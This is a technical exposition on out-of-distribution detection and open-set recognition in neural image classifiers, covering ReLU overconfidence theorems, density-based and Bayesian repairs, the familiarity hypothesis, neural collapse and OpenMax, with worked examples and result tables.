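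The theorem requires that V has no two identical rows in any polytope. If dog and frog had identical rows, their logits would differ by a constant amount along every ray, and with equal constants each class could end with a probability of 0.5. The condition also fails in a region where every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero, because the logits there are constant. Even with distinct rows, two classes' logits can tie for the fastest growth in certain directions. Those directions have zero volume, so the theorem holds for almost every x.

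The proof does not depend on how the network got its weights. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) stresses this distinction between what an architecture can represent and what gradient descent converges to. The example with logits 2x and 0 could be a linear classifier on a hand-designed feature, so learning features and classifier together is not what makes softmax confident far from the training data.

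Temperature scaling makes confidence rise more slowly with distance, but it cannot remove the effect. This common correction divides all logits by a constant T, usually chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out examples of the known classes. With T = 10, confidence at x = 3 drops from 0.9975 to 0.646, but it reaches 0.9975 again at x = 30.

The maximum logit score does not always rise with softmax confidence. If the logits are −x and −3x, the gap between them is 2x, so confidence approaches 1 as x grows. But the largest logit, −x, falls without limit, which would correctly lead to rejection. With logits of 2x and 0, the gap is the same, but the largest logit rises along with confidence. The theorem constrains the differences between logits, not whether the largest one rises or falls.

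### A logit that fades with distance

Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms that decay with distance from the training examples. Suppose there is one training dog, and at distance r from it the dog logit is 5e^(−r²) and the frog logit is 0. The softmax confidence in dog is 0.993 at r = 0, 0.863 at r = 1, and about 0.5002 at r = 3, which is nearly an even split.

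For K classes, Hein and colleagues proved that every class probability lies within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

$$r^2\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

Here γ sets the speed of decay, and A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. In the example, γ is 1, A is 5 and K is 2, so beyond a distance of 2.35 the confidence is within 0.01 of 0.5.

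The guarantee holds only if the logits have no bias term. Adding 3 to the dog logit would leave a confidence of 0.953 far from the training data, much as a positive bias gives the radial support vector machine an unbounded region.

A radial network on raw pixels also has the weakness of pixel distance. Measuring the distance r between learned features instead would bring back feature collapse.

### Noise and photographs

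Hein and colleagues tested how soon the effect appears in practice. They generated uniform noise images and searched for the smallest factor α that brought the confidence to 99.9%. For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the median factor was 8.1.

They then tried to remove the problem with a method called adversarial confidence enhancing training, which fills half of each training batch with blurred noise images. For each image, the method searches nearby for the altered version that the network classifies with the highest confidence, and trains the network to give that version equal probabilities for all classes. The median factor rose to 45.3, so the region of high confidence was further out, but it still existed, as the theorem implies.

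The same CIFAR-10 networks also classified several kinds of ordinary image. CIFAR-100 is a companion dataset with 100 different classes.

| Test images | Mean confidence, ordinary training | Mean confidence, adversarial confidence training | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, adversarial confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.948 | – | – |
| Blurred noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
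| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.999 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 | 0.850 | 0.981 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 | 0.872 | 0.858 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.757 | 0.744 | 0.858 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.856 | 0.852 |

The ordinary network was more confident about noise than about photographs of unfamiliar objects. Training on noise lowered its mean confidence on noise to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten classes. It also lowered its confidence on house numbers, which the network had never seen. It did not help with CIFAR-100, where the AUROC fell slightly from 0.856 to 0.852. A network can therefore stop being confident about noise and still be just as likely to accept a photograph from an unknown class.

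The two problems are even more distinct in the networks trained on CIFAR-100. Adversarial confidence training lowered their mean confidence on noise from 0.614 to 0.010, but the median scaling factor stayed at 9.9. The AUROC against CIFAR-10 barely changed, from 0.718 to 0.720. So training can change confidence on noise inside the range of real images without changing the behaviour the theorem describes outside that range.

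### Brightening a photograph without limit

For images, the ray starts at an entirely black picture, and multiplying by α brightens the image. Real pixel values have a maximum, which Hein and colleagues set to 1, so a photograph that already contains one fully bright pixel cannot move any further along its ray. But the theorem concerns the limit as α goes to infinity and puts no upper bound on the factor required. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the median factor after adversarial confidence training was about 3 × 10¹⁵, which would push the pixel values far past 1.

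High confidence also occurs within the permitted range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues took the scaled noise images and clipped every value above 1 back to 1. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still gave 99.9% of them a confidence above 95%. After adversarial confidence training, for which the scaling factors were larger, the share was 3.4%. But scaling by 8.1 and then clipping makes about seven eighths of the values in a noise image fully bright. The result is mostly white with dark specks, so rejecting it is little evidence that a system can reject raccoons.

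The theorem concerns inputs multiplied by a large number, but a raccoon photograph has similar brightness, texture and background to a dog photograph. It probably lies among the polytopes that the training images also occupy, where the theorem does not apply. High confidence on raccoons therefore has to be explained by what the encoder does within that region. A guarantee about distant inputs can also be mathematically sound but useless for images like these, which matters for the repairs that followed.

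### Repairs that model the density of the data

Since no choice of weights avoids the theorem as long as its condition holds, a guarantee requires a change of architecture. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, mix the network's output with equal probabilities for all K classes:

$$p(y\mid x)=w(x)\,p_{\text{net}}(y\mid x)+\big(1-w(x)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

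The densities p_in and p_out are each a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps. p_in models images of the known classes, and p_out models a large collection of miscellaneous images that stand in for unknown classes (known unknowns). The method makes every bump in p_out wider than every bump in p_in, so p_out dominates far from all the data. There, w falls to zero and the class probabilities become equal.

To apply this to the network with logits 2x and 0, let p_in and p_out be single Gaussians centered at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. At x = 1, w is 0.58 and the confidence is 0.72. At x = 3, w is 0.064 and the confidence is 0.53, compared with 0.9975 from softmax alone. The predicted classes stay the same, because mixing in equal probabilities does not change the order of the class probabilities.

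Meinke and Hein also derive an upper bound on confidence that holds throughout a ball around a given point. For 200 noise images, they computed the largest ball in which their model's confidence provably stays within 10% of its minimum, 1/K. They then searched each ball for an image that the method being tested would score higher than the median known test image. The search succeeded every time against both an ordinary network and an ensemble of five networks, on all five datasets. It never succeeded against their own model, as the bound guarantees.

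The guarantee had no visible benefit on ordinary photographs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.873 for the ordinary network and 0.942 for the model with the densities. But outlier exposure, which trains an unmodified network to have low confidence on the same miscellaneous images, reached 0.953, so the extra images can account for the improvement.

Gaussian bumps are too crude to describe photographs in detail. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) therefore replaces the densities with a second, smaller ReLU network that learns to tell known-class images from others. Its output g(x) determines w(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))). The outputs of its last ReLU layer are never negative, and the method forces all the weights on them to be negative. As an input moves out along a ray, those outputs normally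 grow, which drives g to minus infinity and w to zero.

In one dimension, let g(x) = 3 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = 3 − |x|. At x = 1, w is 0.88. At x = 10, w is 0.0009 and the combined confidence is 0.5005. The second network is also a ReLU network, so it becomes extremely confident far from the data, as the 2018 theorem predicts. The sign constraint ensures that it becomes confident in "unknown".

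This network also allows a proof that changing an unknown image by up to 0.01 per pixel value will not raise the network's confidence above a computed bound. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, built such guarantees into the classifier itself and claimed almost no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The later paper reports 91% accuracy for that approach and about 87% for its own retrained versions, against 95% for an ordinary network. Using a separate second network keeps accuracy at 95%.

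Meinke and colleagues used OpenImages, a different collection of photographs, as their known unknowns, and again the rejection of similar classes did not improve. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.777 with ordinary training, 0.774 with outlier exposure and 0.766 with their method. They note that none of the methods separated these two datasets well.

### Repairs that treat the weights as uncertain

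A Bayesian network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages the predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the case of two classes with Gaussian distributions over the weights. If only the last layer is uncertain, the averaged probability of the first class is approximately σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and

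$$z=\frac{\mu\cdot\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\,\phi}}$$

Here φ is the feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the last layer's weights. Far out along a ray, the features grow in proportion to the distance, and so do the numerator and the square root. As a result, z approaches a constant and the confidence stays below 1.

Confidence far from the training data may still be high when a fixed weight is replaced with a distribution. Suppose the weight 2 in the dog logit becomes a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1. The confidence is then 0.845 at x = 1, among the training dogs, and 0.944 at x = 3, and it approaches 0.961 as x grows. Raising the variance to 16 lowers the limit to about 0.69, but it also lowers the confidence at x = 1 to 0.68, so a remote input along this ray still scores higher than a typical dog.

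Kristiadi and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and makes it widest in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss. In a real network, which has many features, an input that activates an unusual combination of them can therefore get a much larger variance than a known input, and a lower confidence. They tested CIFAR-10 networks on uniform noise images scaled by 2,000. The ordinary network had a mean confidence of 98.7% on these images and an AUROC of 0.109, far worse than chance. Making only the last layer Bayesian lowered the confidence to 17.4% and raised the AUROC to 1.000.

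That success comes partly from tuning the width of the prior distribution to get low confidence on uniform noise. On MNIST, the last-layer version still had 99.9% confidence on the scaled noise, although a version that covered all layers lowered it to 55.6%. The theorem covers only two classes, so this failure with ten does not contradict it. Against house numbers, which a network could plausibly receive as inputs, the last-layer version raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964.

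Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, trace the remaining confidence to how fast variance grows. With finitely many ReLU features, the variance of a logit grows with the square of the distance from the data, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. They add a Gaussian process equivalent to infinitely many ReLU features, whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, and the confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes K. The Gaussian process has zero mean and almost no variance near the data, so it can be added to a trained Bayesian network without changing the network's predictions there.

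In the one-dimensional example, an added variance of x³/3 makes the confidence peak at about 0.89 near x = 2.5. The confidence then falls slowly and is still 0.63 at x = 100. A guarantee about the limit can therefore hold even when a fairly remote input gets a higher confidence than a typical dog at x = 1, which gets 0.83.

An ensemble of ordinary networks can also become certain far from the training data, because its members need not disagree there. If five networks each become certain, their average confidence in the most common prediction tends to 1 when all five agree and to 0.8 when only four do. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that several other measures of uncertainty also settle at fixed values far from the data, for single ReLU classifiers and for ensembles of them.

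### A guarantee along rays, and an unknown class inside the strip

*PRESCRIBE* (2025), a method for predicting how single cells respond to interventions, applies these ideas with a density model on the features instead of the pixels. It relies on a similar theorem. If the encoder is a ReLU network and the rows of its matrix V are linearly independent in every polytope, then under a mild condition on the density, the density at the features falls to zero along almost every ray. The system can treat low density as a lack of evidence.

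The earlier infinite-strip example, where the encoder outputs only x₁ and the system accepts features between 0.5 and 1.5, satisfies this theorem but still accepts the unknown input (1, 5). The ray from the origin through (1, 5) leaves the strip at (1.5, 7.5), and beyond that point the density can fall as in the theorem. But at (1, 5) the feature is 1, the same as for the known class, so the density there is just as high.

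### Networks that are not piecewise affine

*Exactness at Inference* cautions that people often overstate the scope of the 2018 theorem, which covers only ReLU networks. The proof does not carry over directly to transformers. Their attention layers multiply features by weights that depend on the input, and their normalisation layers divide features by a measure of their spread, so the network does not consist of finitely many affine pieces.

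Many vision transformers apply layer normalisation just before the last layer. This rescales the feature vector to a standard spread and then applies a learned scale and shift, which limits the vector's length. The logits are therefore bounded too, so softmax confidence cannot tend to 1 however extreme the input. But the bound does not make confidence fall. With two classes, a logit gap of 10 gives a confidence of 0.99995, and an input far from every training example can have the same gap as a typical image of a dog.

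## Where do unknown classes land in a learned feature space?

Unlike the extreme inputs in the theorem on ReLU networks, ordinary photographs of unknown classes usually have shorter feature vectors than photographs of known classes. These vectors tend to gather in the middle of the feature space, between the known classes.

When features are measured rather than learned, an unknown class may land far from the known ones. Fisher's iris data gives petal and sepal measurements for flowers of three species. If a system were trained only on versicolor and virginica, the third species, setosa, would stand out because its petals are much shorter. Most setosa flowers would be outliers, the kind of unknown that a limit on open space risk handles well.

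Vaze and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured the length of the feature vector for images from all ten. The vectors were much shorter for the four unknown classes. Tack and colleagues (2020) found the same in a network that learned without class labels. Several groups have published two-dimensional plots in which unknown classes fill the centre and known classes form clusters around it. These plots are weaker evidence than the measured lengths, since a point can look central merely because it differs from the others in directions the plot leaves out.

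Dietterich and Guyer (2022) looked for the reason by counting active features. In their network, also trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, about 10 features had activations above 1 for an image of a known class, compared with about 6 for an image of an unknown class. Images of unknown classes had fewer active features at all but the very lowest thresholds.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer concluded that a classifier using the maximum logit score rejects an image as unknown mainly because the image lacks familiar features, not because the classifier detects anything new in it. They call this the familiarity hypothesis.

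Suppose the dog logit is twice the sum of three features, which respond to fur, a dog's muzzle and a dog's ears, and the frog and bird logits stay at 0. A typical dog activates each feature at 2, so its dog logit is 12. A raccoon activates the fur feature at 2, the muzzle feature at 0.5 and the ear feature at 0, so its dog logit is 5. With a threshold of 8, the system rejects the raccoon even though no feature responds to its ringed tail. A fire engine activates none of the three features, so its dog logit is 0.

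So the system can still reject the raccoon even if the encoder discards the raccoon's distinctive features, as long as the raccoon lacks enough of the distinctive features of dogs. But the softmax confidence for the same raccoon is 0.987, because frog and bird are even less plausible. Softmax only compares the classes with each other, so much of the drop from 12 to 5 doesn't show in the confidence.

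Feature magnitude is one of two things that determine a logit:

$$\text{logit}_k=\lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert\cos\theta_k+b_k$$

Here θ_k is the angle between the feature vector z and the weight vector w_k. An unknown can get a low score because its feature vector is short or because it points away from every class's weight vector.

Cross-entropy favors long vectors for known images. If the constants b_k are zero, doubling the length of a correctly classified image's vector doubles the correct logit's lead over the others and lowers the loss. Training lengthens an unknown image's vector only to the extent that the image activates the same features. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Tack and colleagues' network had no class logits.

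Where the unknowns land also affects which part of open space matters in practice. A threshold on the maximum logit accepts everything beyond a plane for each class, so the accepted region is unbounded, as it is for a linear support vector machine. But if most unknown photographs land in the middle, they fall on the rejected side of all those planes, and the open space that matters for them is between the known classes.

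### Blurring the object out of the photograph

If the hypothesis is right, the features missing from an unknown image should be ones that describe objects, not backgrounds. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs in which annotators outlined the objects. They kept only images with a single object and dropped people and chairs because these often appear with other objects. That left too few images for training, so they added about 295,000 from related ImageNet classes.

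The eight known classes were aeroplanes, bicycles, birds, boats, dining tables, dogs, potted plants and trains. The seven unknown classes were bottles, buses, cars, cats, motorbikes, sofas and TV monitors.

They then made a copy of each known image with the object heavily blurred and everything else unchanged. If a feature's activation changes between the original and the copy, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. The test can miss features that respond only to the object's outline, because blurring leaves the outline intact.

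For each feature and class, Dietterich and Guyer averaged the drop in activation caused by blurring. A feature whose activation drops by more than 0.02 on average is a presence feature for that class, since it responds to something on the object. A feature whose activation rises by more than 0.02 on average is an absence feature. Either kind can count for or against the class, depending on the sign of its weight in the logit, so there are four types.

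To explain the score of an unknown image, they compared each feature's contribution to a class's logit (its activation times its weight) with its average contribution in images that belong to the class. The last column gives the shortfall for the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit of all:

| Feature type | Effect of blurring on activation | Weight for the class | Drop in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
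| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | 6.232 |
| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | 1.114 |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | 0.050 |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | 0.130 |

Positive presence features, such as the dog's muzzle in the earlier example, account for about 83% of the total. Negative absence features account for another 15%. They lower the logit when something the class normally has is missing, so they also measure familiarity.

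That image was the easiest to reject and could be unrepresentative, but across all 857 unknown images, positive presence features explained almost all of the variation in the score. The unknowns with the highest logits activated these features more strongly than the average known image. A cat image that activates the dog features more strongly than a typical dog image will pass any threshold that accepts typical dog images.

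The breakdown explains how the score works, but shows little of what else the encoder may have recorded. If a feature responded to ringed tails but had a weight of zero for every class, it would not affect any logit and so would not appear in this analysis. Determining whether such features exist requires a score that uses the whole feature vector.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer derived and tested three predictions from the hypothesis. The first was that the maximum logit score would outperform the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. That distance weights features by how much they vary, whether or not they matter for the class, whereas a logit uses only the features learned as relevant to its class.

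They compared the two on five sets of known and unknown classes, along with softmax confidence and DICE, a method that sets 90% of the last layer's weights to zero and keeps those that contribute most to each class. For the two ImageNet tests, they used sets of 1,000 unknown classes chosen by Vaze and colleagues for their distance from the known classes in a semantic tree. The "easy" classes are far away and the "hard" ones are close. All figures are AUROCs:

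| Dataset | Known / unknown classes | Maximum logit | Softmax confidence | DICE | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.868 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 / 10 | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 / 4 | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.771 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard | 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.733 | 0.515 |

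The maximum logit rejected unknowns better than the Mahalanobis distance on every dataset, by between 0.18 and 0.36. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the distance did worse than chance. These results run against the theory of open space risk, because a threshold on the Mahalanobis distance accepts only a bounded region around each class average, while a threshold on the maximum logit accepts an unbounded region.

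The maximum logit's lead over softmax confidence was much smaller, at most 0.033. The drop from 12 to 5 in the raccoon example suggested a larger gap, so the two scores must agree far more often in trained networks than in that example.

Features may contain useful information even when a distance score performs poorly, since the oracle that Li and colleagues trained on labelled unknowns did much better with the same features. But the oracle, too, may have done so by detecting the absence of familiar features.

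The second prediction was that hiding part of a known object would make the system reject it. Dietterich and Guyer used the blurred PASCAL images as an extreme case. The AUROC for known against unknown images fell from 0.671 with the originals to 0.540 when the objects in the known images were blurred and the unknown images were unchanged.

The fall is well outside the confidence intervals, but it doesn't clearly distinguish the familiarity hypothesis from its rivals, because erasing the object removes most of the evidence that any method could use to recognise the class. The remaining 0.540 has a 95% interval of 0.509 to 0.571, so known images still scored slightly higher than unknown ones when the object was little more than an outline. Some familiarity presumably comes from the outline or the background.

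The third prediction was the most useful in practice: if rejection depends on how well the network detects familiar features, then training it to recognise additional classes should improve those features and therefore rejection. Dietterich and Guyer drew 10 known and 10 unknown classes at random from CIFAR-100 and used the other 80 as auxiliary classes. They trained one network on the 10 known classes and another on all 90 labelled classes. For both, they took the maximum over only the 10 known logits. Adding the auxiliary classes raised the AUROC, averaged over five random draws, from 0.757 to 0.886.

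This is consistent with the loss, because cross-entropy depends on at most 9 directions in feature space at any moment with 10 classes, and on up to 89 with 90 classes. The features also became more specialised. In the ordinary network, every feature was active (above the 60th percentile of all activations) on between 20% and 65% of known test images. After auxiliary training, many features were active much less often, and five were active on at most 2% of images.

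The eighty extra classes improved the familiar features but did not turn the unknown classes into outliers. The unknown classes still activated fewer features than the known ones, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.588, compared with 0.886 for the maximum logit on the same features.

Two details limit how far the result generalises. Adding the auxiliary classes increased the training data about ninefold, which could have helped even without the extra variety. And CIFAR-100's classes come in 20 groups of five related classes, so with 80 auxiliary classes, nearly every unknown class was closely related to one in the training set. The gain might be smaller for unknown classes unrelated to any auxiliary class.

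Dietterich and Guyer compare the limitation to an experiment by Blakemore and Cooper (1970), who raised kittens to see only vertical or only horizontal lines. The cats later hardly responded to a rod held in the direction they had never seen. Dietterich and Guyer suggest that deep networks may likewise detect only the kinds of variation present in their training data.

### When familiarity misleads

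A score that measures familiarity fails when an image from a known class is less familiar than one from an unknown class. In the earlier example, if a fence hides the dog's muzzle and ears, only the fur feature is active and the logit drops from 12 to 4. That is below the raccoon's 5, so no threshold can accept this dog and reject the raccoon.

The opposite error occurs when a dog and a raccoon appear in one photograph. The dog activates all the familiar features, the logit stays at about 12, and the system misses the raccoon. If such pairs are likely, Dietterich and Guyer recommend running an object detector first and scoring each object separately. That helps only if the detector also finds objects of unknown classes. For the longer term, they suggest learning to detect "interesting image content" of any kind. A region that clearly contains something but activates few learned features could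 then indicate an unknown object.

Someone can also deliberately alter an image to raise its familiarity score. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that this would be easy, and Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023) confirmed it for one dataset and one architecture in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*.

All of these cases involve something unusual about the photograph. A fourth failure can happen with an ordinary photograph if the unknown class looks very much like a known one. A wolf that has nearly all the dog features gets a dog logit nearly as high as a real dog's. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) call this the "familiarity trap" in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*.

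### Close relatives of a known class

Lang and colleagues measured how the rejection of unknown classes depends on their resemblance to known ones. They used iNat2021, which has about 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species, and trained networks from scratch on either 745 bird species or 1,501 insect species. Training from scratch matters because a pretrained network might already have been trained on some of the "unknown" species.

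They sorted the remaining species by hops, the number of steps up the biological classification to a group that also contains a known species. An unknown bird at one hop belongs to the same genus as a known bird. Beyond four hops, the unknown species are not birds (or, for the other network, not insects), and at seven hops they are plants and fungi.

At one hop, the maximum logit score had an AUROC of 0.680 for birds and 0.753 for insects. The same networks correctly identified 67.4% of known birds and 82.9% of known insects. AUROC generally rose with distance, as the hypothesis implies, but almost any account of rejection would also imply that similar classes are harder to reject.

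Contrary to the trend, AUROC dropped between six and seven hops, so plants and fungi were harder to reject than some animals more closely related to the known classes. Lang and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that plants often appear in the background of bird and insect photographs, so the network would have been trained on images of plants even though no label referred to them.

The best score also depended on the number of hops. Lang and colleagues compared the maximum logit, the distance to the nearest training image in feature space, and the disagreement among five networks trained from different starting weights. For birds at one hop, the five-network ensemble had an AUROC of 0.701 with the maximum logit, 0.641 with the nearest neighbour and 0.670 with disagreement. The maximum logit scored highest up to six hops, and disagreement scored highest at seven.

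Dietterich and Guyer argued that modelling uncertainty on top of familiarity-based features would bring only modest gains. The results up to six hops are consistent with this. At seven hops, where the images lie completely outside the subject the networks were trained on, using disagreement between the networks does bring some gain.

In Lang and colleagues' tests on birds, networks trained to name species rejected unknowns better than networks trained to name only the genus, family or order. This held at every distance they tested, even when the unknowns belonged to a different family or order. Like the auxiliary classes, finer labels force the encoder to keep more distinctions.

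Lang and colleagues then tried to weaken the familiarity trap directly. They reasoned that features shared by a whole genus make an unknown member look familiar, so the encoder should rely on features specific to each species. They trained it to make species easy to predict and broader groups hard to predict. For comparison, they trained a second encoder to make both easy to predict.

| Training | Birds, one hop | Insects, one hop |
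|---|---|---|
| Species labels only | 0.680 | 0.753 |
| Broader groups easy to predict | 0.693 | 0.766 |
| Broader groups hard to predict | 0.699 | 0.766 |

The proposed method helped a little, but the opposite treatment helped nearly as much for birds and equally for insects. Discouraging the broader groups moved unknown species away from their closest known relatives, and encouraging them moved unknown species closer, yet the AUROC rose both times. With ensembles of five networks, the proposed method led more clearly for birds (0.727 against 0.711). The proposed method also consistently made rejection worse for more distant unknowns. The shared-features explanation may be right, but these results support it only weakly.

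Feature magnitude also becomes a less reliable signal when classes are similar. In *SpHOR*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025) measured how well magnitude alone separates known from unknown classes on datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. They tried two common additions to training. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1, and mixup trains on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions.

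| Additions to training | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.713 | 0.842 | 0.711 |
| Label smoothing | 0.791 | 0.869 | 0.829 |
| Mixup | 0.654 | 0.725 | 0.558 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.904 | 0.850 |

These AUROCs range from nearly chance to about 0.90, so whether unknown classes get short feature vectors depends partly on the training recipe. The loss used to train these encoders normalises its vectors to length 1 before scoring them, which is further evidence that magnitude differences don't depend on a loss that rewards long vectors.

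Mixup on its own made magnitude a worse signal on all three datasets. But the maximum logit's average AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.913 for the easier unknown classes and from 0.794 to 0.809 for the harder ones. Bahavan and colleagues also found that mixup widened the angle between unknown images and the nearest known ones, which evidently made up for the loss in magnitude. The maximum logit can therefore reject unknowns that are not particularly close to the centre, as long as they point away from the known classes.

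### Neural collapse and the empty centre

Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, give a geometric explanation for why unknowns lie nearer the origin. Neural collapse not only draws each class to a point but also arranges those points in a regular pattern. Write μ_c for the average feature vector of class c, μ_G for the average over all training images, and K for the number of classes. As training continues, four things happen together:

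- The features of each class converge on μ_c.
- The vectors μ_c − μ_G become equally long, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(K − 1), the widest equal separation possible.
- The weight vector w_c of each class lines up with μ_c − μ_G.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest average.

Three classes end up 120 degrees apart, and with 1,000 classes each pair is barely more than 90 degrees apart. Liu and Qin combine the first and third points to show that a training image's centred features converge on a multiple of its class's weight vector:

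$$z-\mu_G\;\to\;\lambda\,w_c,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\lVert\mu_c-\mu_G\rVert}{\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

Known classes have to move outward to form this pattern, but training doesn't push unknown classes outward because it doesn't include them. The pattern surrounds μ_G, not the origin, but spreading out still makes the vectors longer on average. If μ_G has length 3 and every class average is 4 away from it, the root-mean-square length of the class averages is 5, while an unknown that lands on μ_G has length 3.

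The equations describe only training images, so the idea that unknowns stay near the centre is a hypothesis. Liu and Qin checked it on trained networks. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, the features of known images aligned more closely with their predicted class's weights than the features of house-number photographs did. By the 50th pass through the training data, long before full collapse, a score that combined this alignment with feature magnitude had an AUROC of 0.944 against the house numbers, compared with 0.913 for softmax confidence. *MahaVar* (2026) also reports that the pattern starts to form before training converges, across many architectures. *BootOOD* (2025) reports that collapse makes feature magnitudes consistent across known classes, which would allow a single magnitude threshold for all of them.

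A particular unknown may still land outside the middle. In the three-class test by Li and colleagues, the unknown dogs landed among the cats. Collapse could make such cases worse, since an encoder that sends every cat to one point may send a dog there too.

Recent work disagrees about which effect is stronger. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, using four datasets of unknown classes. Layers with more collapse were better at detecting unknowns (correlation 0.77). But the more collapsed layers are usually the later ones, which also differ from earlier layers in other ways, so the correlation does not show that adding collapse to a given layer would help.

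In contrast, *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a more direct intervention, a penalty pulling each class's features towards their centre, made detection worse. Its own method normalises the length of the feature vector and applies a Mahalanobis distance to features from several layers, so the distance's poor results in Dietterich and Guyer's tests do not hold for every way of using it. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes another failure to collapse. It argues that training concentrates the variation in features into a few directions that separate the known classes, so the network misses some unknown inputs with simple geometric structure.

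Researchers even disagree about what one earlier experiment found. Haas and colleagues normalised feature vectors to a fixed length during training. Harun and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that normalisation induces collapse and so improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it as evidence that representations close to collapse harm detection, and that normalisation partly repairs the damage. Neither "more collapse is better" nor "more collapse is worse" can be treated as a general rule until someone varies collapse while holding the rest of training fixed, and tests detection on unknown classes that resemble the known ones.

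Harun and colleagues also measured more directly what the features retain, by training new classifiers on each layer's features to tell the unknown classes apart. More collapse went with worse results, with a correlation of −0.60. The familiarity hypothesis explains how both correlations can hold. Rejecting a raccoon and a fox requires only that both lack enough dog features, but telling them apart requires features that describe raccoons and foxes, which later layers tend to lose.

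*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) reports something similar for concepts outside ImageNet's classes. In networks trained on ImageNet, different images of cats, dogs or cars produced similar activation patterns, while different images of rangoli (a South Asian art form made of geometric and floral patterns) or different microscopy images produced much less consistent ones. The networks may still extract useful features from these images without organising them by concept. However, two concepts are a small sample. Some of the inconsistency may also come from the images rather than the networks, because microscopy images can show anything from cells to crystals.

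## Do distance and density tests work on learned features?

The maximum logit measures how strongly an input activates the features of a known class, but not how far its feature vector lies from those of the training images. Several post-hoc scores, which use a trained network without changing its weights, take that distance into account. They work well when the unknown images come from a different dataset, but much less well when the unknown classes resemble the known ones.

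### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax that compares whole lists of logits. Each class has a characteristic pattern of logits. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark gets a high logit for hammerheads, fairly high logits for other sharks and whales, and a low one for baseballs.

OpenMax builds a model of each known class in three steps:

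1. Average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure each of those images' distance from the average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances (20 per class in the paper's experiments).

For a new input, the fitted distribution gives a value W between 0 and 1 for each class. W is near 0 at ordinary distances from the class average and approaches 1 beyond the largest training distances. OpenMax then lowers the highest logits and adds whatever it removes to a new "unknown" logit:

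$$\hat v_i=v_i\,(1-r_iW_i),\qquad \hat v_{\text{unknown}}=\sum_i v_i\,r_iW_i$$

Here v_i is the original logit of class i, and r_i is a weight that shrinks for lower-ranked classes. Softmax turns the new logits, including the unknown one, into probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" is the most probable answer or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose the logits are 6, 2 and 1, and OpenMax revises only the top one, at full weight. The top logit becomes 6(1 − W) and the unknown logit is 6W. If W is 0.9, these are 0.6 and 5.4, and the probability of "unknown" is about 0.95. If W is 0.05, the first class has a logit of 5.7 and a probability of about 0.96. "Unknown" is the most probable class whenever W exceeds 0.5, so in this case OpenMax is equivalent to a threshold on the distance to the predicted class.

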